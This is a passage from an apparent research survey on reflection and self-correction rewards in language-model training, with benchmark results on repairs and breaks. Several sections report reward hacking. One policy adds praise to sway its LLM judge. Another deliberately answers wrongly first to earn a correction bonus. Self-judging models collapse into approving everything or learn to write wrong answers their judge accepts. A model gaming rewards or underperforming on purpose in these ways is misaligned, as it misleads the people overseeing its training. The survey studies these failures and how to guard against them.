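- For some of the data, a program checked the prediction and returned a plain right or wrong.
- The judge's instructions separated content that has one correct value from content that may vary, so praise in place of a fixed value earned nothing.
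- The judge saw only the extracted prediction and never the model's reasoning.

The first remedy may have had a limited effect. The team combined the judge's score and the program's result at a ratio of 9 to 1, each on a scale up to 25. If that ratio is a weighting, the program's result can change the reward by at most 2.5 points, while praise that raised each of the judge's five scores by one point would add 4.5.

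### Why form can still be worth teaching

Gandhi and colleagues provide the best case for encouraging the visible signs of reflection. They trained two small models on Countdown with the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B reached about 30%. From the start, Qwen's responses contained far more verification and backtracking (abandoning an approach that is not working).

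The team then fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that showed these behaviors and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. It did just as well when every example solution ended in a wrong answer, as long as the solutions included the behaviors. The team also trained two controls, one on empty reasoning and one on placeholder tokens that matched the length of the real examples. Both stayed at about 30–35%, so length alone did not help.

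The result supports a plausible argument for rewarding the visible signs of reflection. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy already does some of the time. If a policy never checks its work, an outcome reward has no successful checks to reinforce. A separate reward that gets the policy to write checks, even poor ones, would give the outcome reward checks to select from.

But the experiment did not test such a reward. Gandhi and colleagues taught the behaviors through examples before reinforcement learning began and did not reward them afterwards. When the examples contained four behaviors, reinforcement learning made verification and backtracking more frequent, while working backwards from the target and setting intermediate goals became rarer. A fixed bonus for all four would have worked against this change by also rewarding the two that became rarer.

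A wrong solution can also contain sound checks. In Countdown, a model can correctly reject ten combinations and still never find one that works. When the target is 32, the check "8*35 is 280 which is too high" is true and useful even if the final answer is wrong. The experiment shows that the example solutions did not have to reach the right answer, but not that their checks could be empty or wrong.

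Other results suggest that the quality of the examples matters. Yeo and colleagues built one set of long solutions by prompting models to produce steps from a fixed list, with a stronger model writing the reflections. They took another set from QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that already reasoned at length. Both sets contained about 200,000 solutions with correct answers. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.4% on MATH-500 with the first set and 59.4% with the QwQ set. The gap was wider on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, where it scored 19.2% with the first set and 34.6% with the QwQ set. The sets came from different models, so the artificial structure of the first may not explain the whole difference.

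Chen, Min and colleagues found a larger gap. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 synthetic solutions with built-in reflection lowered its accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 47.0% to 19.7%, while fine-tuning it on 50,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 raised its accuracy to 82.9%. The comparison is unequal because the second set was ten times as large. The model trained on synthetic solutions improved steadily during reinforcement learning, but it needed more training to reach comparable results. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that a poor start can still be useful if it contains the right behaviors.

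Together, these experiments favor teaching reflection through good examples, then training with an outcome reward that determines how much of it remains. If a designer does reward the visible signs of reflection to get it started, the argument supports removing that reward once checks appear regularly.

### When people need to read the reasoning

Rewarding visible signs of reflection also makes them less useful to anyone who reads the reasoning. Suppose that before training, a policy writes "let me verify" in 60% of the responses where it checks its work and in 20% of those where it does not. Seeing the phrase then triples the odds of a real check. If a bonus teaches the policy to write the phrase in every response, seeing it no longer changes the odds, even if the policy checks as often as before.

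A keyword bonus also makes counts of checking words useless for evaluation, because they would only measure how well the policy had learned to earn the bonus. Liu and colleagues counted these words to look for a side effect of RISE, but RISE did not reward their use.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* hides the reasoning from the judge, so no part of the reward depends on how the reasoning sounds. This removes the direct incentive to write reasoning that would raise the judge's score, though the outcome still influences the reasoning. It also means the judge cannot reward a good check or penalize a bad one.

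Some designs need tags so that a program can find the reflection and the second answer. A designer can then make the tags a condition for any reward, as Shao and colleagues did with the layout of proofs. Under that rule, a wrong answer with perfect tags earns nothing, while SRPO gives it 0.75.

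## Using the model's own verdict as the reward

Like a reward for tags or keywords, a training reward that asks the model whether its answer is right and rewards it for saying "yes" needs no answer key. Researchers call this self-rewarding, but they use the same name for a safer design, in which the model learns its verdicts from reference answers and then uses them at test time to decide whether to revise its answer. The first design is riskier because no reference answer corrects the verdict.

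### A trained verdict that decides when to revise

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the safer kind of self-rewarding model in *Self-rewarding correction for mathematical reasoning*. Their model solves a problem, re-examines the solution and writes "[VERIFY] correct" or "[VERIFY] wrong". If the verdict is "wrong", the model writes a new solution and judges again, stopping once the verdict is "correct". During training, the verdict is checked against an answer key, as in RISE, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a trained verifier.

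Base models rarely produce this sequence unprompted, so the team assembled examples in pieces:

1. The model writes 50 solutions to each training problem.
2. It judges each solution eight times, and the team keeps one judgment that agrees with the answer key.
3. If the solution is wrong, a prompt says so and asks for eight corrections. If the solution is right, the prompt still claims that it is wrong and asks for four.

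The team kept right solutions that the model approved, and wrong solutions that it rejected and then corrected. They also kept right solutions that the model mistakenly rejected, provided the revised answer was still right. These last examples teach the model to keep a right answer after misjudging it. The training loss excludes the mistaken verdict, so the model does not learn to write it. Fine-tuning used 32,000 examples, split about evenly between right and wrong first solutions.

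The team then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the last answer was right and 0 otherwise. The verdict was not rewarded directly, but approving a wrong answer lost the reward, as in S2R's outcome-level training. The team tried both PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and PPO gave higher final accuracy. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, with repairs and breaks given as shares of all problems.

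| Training | First → final accuracy | Repairs | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to self-correct | 65.4% → 51.4% | 1.4% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuning on corrections without verdicts | 71.6% → 70.4% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Fine-tuning with verdicts | 72.6% → 77.2% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Fine-tuning with verdicts, then PPO | 75.8% → 80.2% | 4.8% | 0.4% |

Adding verdicts to the fine-tuning did not make the model correct more wrong answers, but it almost stopped the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. On this benchmark, the self-correcting model solved only four more problems than ordinary PPO training on single answers, which reached 79.4%. The margin was wider on OlympiadBench (43.4% against 39.5%) and Minerva Math (38.4% against 33.1%), although the self-correcting model also used more tokens.

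The model's verdicts are biased towards approval. After PPO, it approved 98.6% of its right answers on MATH-500 and rejected 47.6% of its wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 73%. On Minerva Math it rejected only 32.4% of its wrong answers, down from 36.1% before PPO. Most of PPO's improvement came from better first attempts.

Poor verdicts limited how much a Llama 3 model improved in a test by Xiong and colleagues. The fine-tuned model went from 37.1% to 40.3% on MATH using its own verdicts, but reached 46.8% when the researchers replaced them with the answer key's.

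They also tried a reward of 1.5 instead of 1 when a right final answer followed a wrong first one. After 150 steps of PPO, the model's first attempts on MATH-500 were right 18.6% of the time and its final answers 77.6%. They concluded that the model was deliberately answering wrongly and then correcting itself. SCoRe's bonus would encourage the same behavior if a designer credited the whole episode jointly. With a reward of 1.5, a deliberate error earns more on average than a correct first answer whenever the policy would correct it more than two thirds of the time. The model learned to do this even though the answer key marked every answer, so an anchor does not protect against a badly shaped reward.

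### Why an unanchored verdict drifts

Suppose a policy answers half of its questions correctly and approves 90% of its answers, regardless of their quality. If each approval gives a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.90. If the policy learns to approve every answer, the average reward rises to 1.00 but accuracy stays at 50%.

GRPO would push the policy toward approving everything if the reward also trained the verdict's tokens. In a group of ten responses with nine approvals, each approved response scores +0.33 and the rejected one scores −3.00. These scores don't depend on whether the answers are correct, so they don't train the policy to solve problems. But they always raise the probability of writing "correct" relative to "wrong". Once the policy approves everything, all ten scores are zero and learning stops.

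A slightly informative verdict has almost the same problem. Suppose the policy approves 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones.

| Policy | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 0.90 |
| Solves ten more questions in every hundred | 60% | 0.91 |
| Solves every question | 100% | 0.95 |
| Solves no more questions but approves everything | 50% | 1.00 |

Approving everything earns more than solving everything. With an answer key, approving a wrong answer would cost reward, so this shortcut would not pay.

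Training can also widen the gap between reward and accuracy without making the verdict more lenient, because the policy can learn to write wrong answers that the judge is likely to approve. This can happen even if the judge is a separate copy of the model that never changes.

### Grading one's own checklist

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that grades how well it follows instructions. A stronger model first turns each prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response has exactly three bullet points and avoids the word "travel". The model being trained writes a response, then judges it by answering those questions. The reward depends on the share of "yes" answers.

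Without safeguards, the policy's accuracy on IFEval, a set of prompts whose requirements a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, in which the judge approves nearly everything and the reward rises as the responses get worse. They give two causes. The same biases shape the model's writing and its judging, so it is likely to overrate the responses it finds easiest to write. The two roles also share weights, so an update can raise the reward by making the judge more permissive.

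Their remedy combines several votes on each question and trains the judge on judgments whose correct label is known. It also trains the judge on the policy's recent responses, labeling a question "yes" when at least 75% of the votes on it were "yes" and "no" when at most 37.5% were. A penalty discourages "yes" votes on responses that failed the checklist as a whole.

| Version, after 100 steps | IFEval |
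|---|---|
| Before training | 73.89% |
| Labeled judgments, three votes, strong penalty | 74.77% |
| Labeled judgments, three votes, weaker penalty | 75.56% |
| Labeled judgments and recent responses, three votes | 76.27% |
| Labeled judgments and recent responses, eight votes | 77.02% |

The best version gained 3.1 points. Training with a separate 20-billion-parameter judge brought the same starting model to 82.41% in 200 steps. The stabilized runs stopped at step 100, so they do not show whether the safeguards would have kept working until step 400. The version that worked also relied on labeled judgments to anchor the verdict, so it was not fully self-rewarding.

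### Comparing steps instead of approving answers

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes six candidates for each step of a solution and judges them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins and the one with the fewest become a training pair for DPO, and the solution continues from the winner.

General leniency cannot inflate this signal, because rating every step more highly does not change their ranking. Pairwise judgments may also be more reliable. In a test with GPT-4o, comparisons of steps agreed with human judgments 88% of the time, compared with 32% for scores of whole solutions.

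The figures below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, before and after three rounds of self-rewarding.

| Signal | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for whole solutions | 51.9% → 53.1% | 57.1% → 55.8% |
| Comparisons of steps | 51.3% → 55.7% | 55.9% → 60.6% |

About four fifths of the 72B model's gain from comparing steps comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, where the model got three more answers right out of 30 and five more out of 40. On the other four benchmarks, it gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points.

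The judge stayed accurate, at 95.6% for the 72B model both before and after the three rounds. But this test used a fixed set of 500 comparisons, so it doesn't show how well the judge handled the steps the policy wrote as it changed. The later rounds used no outside judgments, but the judge had already learned from about 4,200 comparisons selected by OpenAI's o1 and a reward model trained on labeled reasoning steps.

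The model's style changed in only three rounds. On MATH, the 72B model's solutions shrank from 8.4 steps to 5.5, but the average step grew 58% longer, so total length stayed about the same. Zhang and colleagues link this partly to the judge's preferences.

### Agreement in place of a verdict

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give the model only a topic, and it writes a question and answers it four times. Each answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1, so agreement replaces a stated verdict. The question earns 1 if some but not all of the answers agree. For programming, the model writes five tests along with each problem, and a solution's reward is the fraction of tests it passes.

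The team compared this with a reward for putting the answer in the required format.

| Test | Before training | Format reward only | Self-questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| Codeforces programming problems | 32.0% | not applicable | 39.1% |

On linear equations, the format reward alone accounts for 11 of the 16 points gained. The benefit from agreement is much clearer on multiplication. The figures for all the trained models are the best test accuracy reached within 100 steps, averaged over three runs, so they would not show a later fall in accuracy.

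In one published sample, the model generated the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. It worked out the division as about 3.69, kept only the 3 and answered 235 instead of 235.69. If three of the four answers drop the fraction, they agree with each other, so each gets a reward of 1 and the correct answer gets 0. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues acknowledge that their method can reinforce systematic errors of this kind.

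### When the reward rose and accuracy did not

Longer training runs with majority voting have failed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable rewards, reports that such training can help on small sets of questions. In one case, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. But in another run, the reward's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In a third, the model's response accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. A policy can earn full reward for agreement by giving the same wrong answer every time.

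One study in the synthesis used full-sized training sets to test several rewards that models generate for themselves. Training eventually collapsed with all of them, and even the most stable set-ups lasted only about 1,000 steps. The runs described above were much shorter, at 100 steps.

Stated verdicts have failed in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward based on its own answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that led it, as judge, to answer "Yes". Stopping early avoided the drop, but choosing when to stop required a validation set with known answers.

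In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) compared the judge's verdicts with true accuracy during self-play on GSM8K, with the policy's reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. The policy had become better at producing plausible answers, much as the policy in *Qwen-AgentWorld* learned to add praise for an outside judge.

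### Freezing the judge and softening its scores

Freezing the judge stops training from making it more lenient. When Dash and colleagues used an unchanging copy of the initial policy as the judge, accuracy after 200 steps was 73.83%, almost the same as at the start.

The policy can still learn to exploit a frozen judge. *Checking the Checkers* describes a comparison using self-certainty, a reward for being confident in one's own output. The policy exploited a frozen scorer near step 100, while a scorer that changed with the policy held up for 150 steps. In longer runs elsewhere, scorers that changed with the policy collapsed.

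A frozen judge also becomes less accurate as the policy's outputs change. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) measured this in models that create and judge images. The frozen judge's agreement with an outside panel fell sharply as the generator changed. Updating the judge between training rounds, using labels it had produced itself, restored agreement briefly each time, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

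Another approach replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge's scores, adjusting them to match how often such answers are right. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, compared with 9 to 13 points below for the uncalibrated judge. Calibration made the reward more accurate, but the experiment does not show that it prevents a policy from exploiting its judge, because neither judge's average reward exceeded the true accuracy. Partial credit alone does not prevent exploitation either, since the policy that collapsed in Dash and colleagues' experiment was already receiving it.

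### Bringing in a few reference answers

Giving the judge a small number of reference answers had a much larger effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* reports that training remained stable and accuracy did not collapse when the judge saw the correct answer for 10% of the prompts. Showing it for just 1% also worked. This safeguard requires only a few correct answers, though the evidence for it comes from one training set-up.

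A formal proof can provide the outside check when no answer key exists. *JURY-RL* (2026) takes the majority answer and tries to prove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Accuracy on validation problems rose steadily with this reward, while two rewards based on the model's confidence led to collapse after early gains. Errors could still enter before the proof began, and about 15% of the answers the proof check accepted were wrong.

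Zhou found that making the judge commit to its own answer before ruling works as a safeguard and needs no outside answers. The judge then approved 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt asked it to recompute the solution. Using this procedure as the training reward kept approvals of wrong answers at zero throughout self-play.

Having the judge commit to its own answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem. If the judge and the policy tend to make the same mistake, the judge's answer will confirm the policy's wrong one. *Checking the Checkers* reports the same limit for stabilizing methods that use no outside signal. These methods delay collapse but cannot correct an error that the model makes consistently.

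## Counting the answers a check repairs and the answers it breaks

Training reward can rise while accuracy falls, so testers should judge whether a check works by comparing the answers before and after it. A check changes accuracy only by repairing wrong answers or breaking right ones.

### Two ways to state each rate

The tester marks the first and final answers to a set of problems against an answer key, then counts the repairs and the breaks. Dividing both counts by the number of problems gives rates that add up directly:

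final accuracy − first accuracy = repair rate − break rate

Alternatively, the tester can divide repairs by the number of wrong first answers and breaks by the number of right ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, use this second form. If a is the first accuracy, then

final accuracy = a × (share of right answers kept) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers repaired)

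The first form measures how much accuracy changed, while the second measures how the policy handles right and wrong answers, regardless of the proportion of each it started with.

The table applies both to SCoRe's results on 500 MATH problems. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Gemini 1.5 Flash before training | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 263 | 300 |
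| Repairs | 23 | 29 |
| Repairs as a share of all problems | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Repairs as a share of wrong first answers | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Breaks | 79 | 7 |
| Breaks as a share of all problems | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| Breaks as a share of right first answers | 30.0% | 2.3% |
| Gain between attempts | −11.2 points | +4.4 points |

Readers need to check what a paper's repair and break percentages are shares of. In their text, Kumar and colleagues say repairs rose from 9.5% to 14.5% and breaks fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, but the repair figures are shares of wrong answers and the break figures are shares of all problems. Someone who read both as shares of all problems would think the increase in repairs raised accuracy by five percentage points, when it raised accuracy by 1.2.

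### Where SCoRe's gain came from

On MATH, the gain between attempts improved by 15.6 points, with 14.4 from breaking fewer correct answers and 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. A policy that only repeated its first answers would have achieved 11.2 of the 15.6 points. Repeating answers cannot explain the other 4.4 points, or 22 problems.

The 1.2-point increase slightly understates the change in repairs, because the model repaired a larger share of its wrong first answers after training, when there were 200 of them, down from 237. But chance could plausibly explain the rise from 23 repairs to 29, though not the fall in breaks from 79 to 7.

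On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the pattern reverses. Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 13 answers (7.9% of all problems) before training and 25 (15.2%) after it, while the number it broke fell from 8 (4.9%) to 5 (3.0%). SCoRe trained one model mainly to leave right answers alone and the other mainly to fix wrong programs, a difference that the gain between attempts does not show by itself.

Rates from one round of revision may not hold over many rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the shares of right answers kept and wrong answers repaired as constant from round to round. Accuracy then approaches

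share of wrong answers repaired ÷ (share of wrong answers repaired + share of right answers broken)

With the figures above, repeated revision would lower the untrained model's accuracy to 24% and raise the SCoRe model's to 86%. But Kumar and colleagues trained the SCoRe model for only one round of correction and warn that later rounds may be less effective. Errors that survive one revision are also probably harder to fix, which would lower the repair rate.

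### Why a repair rate alone proves nothing

Two of the fine-tuned models that Kumar and colleagues compared with SCoRe, plain STaR and plain Pair-SFT, each repaired 5.4% of the problems. But the STaR model broke 19.6% and the Pair-SFT model only 3.6%, so the Pair-SFT model finished 13 points ahead.

For example, suppose a policy's first answers are right 60% of the time. Whenever its check flags an answer as wrong, the policy tries the problem again, which fixes 30% of the flagged answers that were wrong and breaks 30% of those that were right.

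| Checker | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Repairs | Breaks | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 50% | 10% | 6.0% | 1.8% | 64.2% |
| Indiscriminate | 50% | 50% | 6.0% | 9.0% | 57.0% |

Both checkers flag half of the wrong answers, so both repair 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 6% of all problems, even though the indiscriminate checker flags answers no better than a coin toss would. Only the number of correct answers each one breaks distinguishes them. A low break rate is also not enough evidence on its own, because a policy that never revises breaks nothing.

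The selective checker would do harm if the policy were more accurate to begin with. At a first accuracy of 90%, with the other figures unchanged, it would repair 1.5% of the problems and break 2.7%. When solving again fixes and spoils answers at the same rate, checking helps only if

(share of wrong answers flagged) ÷ (share of right answers flagged) > a ÷ (1 − a)

The right side is 1.5 at 60% accuracy and 9 at 90%. A more accurate policy may break fewer of its right answers when it solves the problems again, so it would need to repair a smaller share of its wrong ones. Even so, the arithmetic helps explain how asking GPT-4 to review its answers could lower its 95.5% accuracy on grade-school mathematics.

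Changing the prompt is enough to raise the repair rate. Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked Llama3-8B-Instruct to reconsider its answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions where its initial accuracy was 62.3%. When they repeated the question, the model repaired 29.8% of its wrong answers and kept 86.0% of its right ones, which raised accuracy to 64.8%. When they told it to look for errors, it repaired 62.3% of its wrong answers but kept only 54.6% of its right ones, which by the formula above lowers accuracy to about 57.5%.

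On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so these shares also measure how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones. Their average, a form of balanced accuracy, is 57.9% for the repeated question and 58.5% for the critical prompt. The critical prompt made the model change its answers much more often but hardly improved its ability to pick out the wrong ones.

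### Comparing a check with simply answering again

A second answer can repair a wrong first answer by luck. To measure how often this happens, a tester can sample a fresh answer to the same question without showing the model its first attempt. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is p × (1 − p), the same as the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one. Repairs and breaks therefore balance on average for every question and over the whole set.

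This balance holds only when repairs and breaks are counted as shares of all problems. Suppose a policy solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so its accuracy is 60%. If it answers every question again without access to its first answers, it repairs its answers to 15% of all problems and breaks its answers to another 15%. But it has repaired 37.5% of the wrong answers and broken only 25% of the right ones. A tester who looked only at those last two percentages might wrongly conclude that the policy can detect its own errors.

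Both attempts must also use the same sampling settings. Otherwise the second answers could be better or worse for reasons unrelated to checking.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, provide a large set of paired counts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and sampled answers throughout training. They then asked for each answer again, with an added cue to reconsider and think step by step.

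| Task | Pairs of answers | Accuracy: first → second | Repairs | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 320,000 | 32.2% → 40.6% | 50,574 | 23,500 |
| Cryptic crosswords | 83,200 | 9.7% → 10.2% | 5,380 | 5,004 |

On the crosswords, the second pass repaired and broke nearly equal numbers of answers, as would happen if the model had answered again from scratch. It broke 62% of the few answers the model had first gotten right.

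On MATH-500, the model repaired 23.3% of its wrong answers and broke 22.8% of its right ones. Repairs outnumbered breaks by two to one because the model started with more wrong answers than right ones. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the effect is more than random flipping, and it does exceed the fresh-answer baseline. But a second attempt that was better on average could produce the same figures even if the model never judged the first.

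### When a test has already found the error

When an outside test tells the model which answers failed and only those get a second try, the model can't break a correct answer. Even a retry without reflection can then raise accuracy but not lower it. The value of reflection is therefore the improvement over a retry without it, and *Reflect, Retry, Reward* doesn't make that comparison.

Verma (2026) made this comparison in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, using small Qwen2.5-Coder models on 378 programming tasks. After a failed test, each model had up to eight retries under one of four prompts. The figures are the shares of tasks solved.

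| Prompt for each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| The original task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Also the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Also the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Also a request to diagnose the failure in words | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Compared with no retry, the smallest model gained 12.2 points when it retried with the test output and 18.3 points when it started afresh. At every model size, the test output made no statistically detectable difference beyond a bare notice of failure.

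Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, where a model that sees its failed program tends to make only small edits to it. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. Written diagnosis reduced anchoring. At 7B, it scored 0.8 points higher than fresh attempts, a statistically insignificant difference, and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

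Seeing the failed program hurt performance less in models with better first attempts, a pattern that also appeared in DeepSeek-Coder models. The experiment used one benchmark of short functions and one wording of the request for a diagnosis. It does not show that a much stronger model would do worse after seeing its failed program.

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight larger models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the open-ended task of writing new trick questions. Each question needed an intuitive wrong answer and could not be copied from published ones. Three language models judged the results. Each model then retried its failed questions, either with one of three forms of reflection or with a plain request for a replacement.

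The share of valid questions rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, averaged over the four kinds of retry. The plain request did about as well as two of the three forms of reflection. The third, a written explanation of the failure, did better overall, but the difference was not significant in six of the eight models.

When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as the original 85.4% of the time. That is about 11 points above the 74.7% expected by chance, which is high because a few kinds of failure, such as copying a known question, were very common. The judges agreed only moderately with human raters. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having another attempt. Their results from plain retries support this for two forms of reflection, but less clearly for written explanations.

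### Candidate answers inside one long response

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, keeps working and reaches it again several times before it finishes. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counted repairs and breaks within such responses. A language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and a rule-based program compared each candidate with the answer key. The study treated everything after the first candidate as reflection.

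The study covered eight open models, from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks, with 3,427 responses from each model. More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, meaning that a right answer was followed by another right answer or a wrong answer was repeated. Repairs usually made up less than 2% of reflections. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

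The models also reflected more on benchmarks where their first answer was more often right. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 6.9 candidate answers per response on MATH-500, where 92.2% of its first candidates were right, and 4.3 on AIME 2024, where 81.7% were.

Kang and colleagues then asked why training on long responses full of confirmations still helps. They collected correct responses that repeated the right answer more than six times, cut them at each of the first six candidate answers, and had the original model write the ending. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. The responses cut at the sixth candidate were longer, so that set covered only 3,405 questions, compared with 6,754 for the set cut at the first.

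They fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these sets. The table shows how much more accurate the two models were, on average, after training on the sixth-candidate set than after training on the first-candidate set.

| Source of the training responses | Total difference | From better first answers | From reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 points | 3.75 points | 0.30 points |
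| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 points | 2.65 points | 1.15 points |

Better first answers accounted for almost all of the difference when the examples were Qwen3-8B's responses, and for most of it when they were DeepSeek-R1's, where reflection contributed about 30%.

Training on more examples of successful correction did not make the models better at fixing wrong answers. Kang and colleagues built five training sets from the same 6,000 problems, with corrective responses for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. The chance that a wrong candidate led to a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend as that share grew. Kumar and colleagues had also found that fine-tuning on examples of correction barely taught a model to correct itself.

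Reinforcement learning produced a similar split. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection by 0.1 points. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

### What stopping early costs

If reflection mostly confirms the first answer, stopping it early could save tokens. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. That 3.8-point loss is about as large as the 3.5-point gain from reflection.

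They then added a second small model, which read the question and predicted whether reflection would help. If so, the reasoning continued to the third candidate. This version saved 24.5% of the tokens and scored 81.8%, a loss of 2.9 points. The share of wrong final answers rose from 15.3% to 18.2%, an increase of almost a fifth.

### Objections to the count

The 90% figure combines confirmations of right answers with confirmations of wrong ones. A working check should confirm a right answer, and these eight models' first candidates were right between 61.5% and 89.1% of the time. Only confirmations of wrong answers are missed errors, so the two kinds need separate counts.

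The 2% figure is a share of reflections, so it can't be compared directly with SCoRe's 5.8% of problems. Frequent confirmation lowers the share of reflections that are repairs without undoing any repairs. If a response repairs its answer once and then confirms it seven times, only one of its eight reflections is a repair, even though the check changed the outcome.

Easy problems also leave few wrong answers to repair. The next table shows the average across the eight models on each benchmark, calculated from the paper's detailed results. The last column is the gain divided by the share of first candidates that were wrong.

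| Benchmark | First candidate right | Final answer right | Gain | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.2% | 73.8% | 0.6 | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1% | 64.2% | 2.1 | 5% |
| AMC | 88.4% | 89.0% | 0.6 | 5% |
| OlympiadBench | 69.1% | 75.1% | 6.0 | 19% |
| MATH-500 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 3.8 | 42% |

Reflection could gain at most nine points on MATH-500, and it gained almost four. The overall averages obscure this substantial effect. The objection does not apply to the two AIME sets, where the models had many more errors to repair and removed few of them.

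Some apparent repairs may come from the counting method. When people checked 426 of the marked candidates, they accepted about 94%. The program records a repair that never happened if it counts an intermediate number as a wrong first answer, and it misses a real repair if it overlooks an early wrong answer. Changes in how an answer is written can also look like repairs. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers after reaching an initial answer, and all five corrections concerned formatting.

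The most serious objection is that the count misses corrections made before the first answer. If a policy working on 17 × 24 corrects 17 × 4 from 58 to 68 before it writes any answer, Kang and colleagues count the correction as ordinary reasoning and the result as a correct first answer. A policy that corrected every mistake this way would have perfect first answers and no repairs. So when training improves first answers, the model may have become better at solving problems, at checking steps along the way, or both.

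d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked inside the reasoning, but for changes of strategy, not checks in general. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found such changes in 6.3% of the responses. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 28.2% of responses with a change of strategy and 66.1% of those without one. Harder problems explain part of that gap. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a change still went with accuracy about eight points lower when they compared responses to the same problem.

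They read this as evidence that such shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning rather than working self-correction. But a model has more reason to change course when its response has already gone wrong, so lower accuracy does not show that the change was a mistake. The judge also looked for a new strategy, so it would not have counted the correction of a single multiplication.

### Evidence from 2026

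*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reaches a harsher conclusion than Kang and colleagues did. It compares the first complete solution in a response with the later ones, using five open reasoning models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. On AIME 2025, later solutions turned a right first answer into a wrong one in 13.0% to 18.8% of cases and repaired a wrong one in 4.3% to 7.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they broke a right answer in 14.1% to 21.2% of cases and repaired a wrong one in 0.9% to 3.3%.

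These percentages exclude every case in which both the first and later solutions were right, so they overstate how often breaks and repairs occur. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the figures are 15.5% for breaks and 5.4% for repairs. If its first answers were right 67.9% of the time, as in Kang and colleagues' test, those figures would correspond to about 5.9% and 2.1% of all responses.

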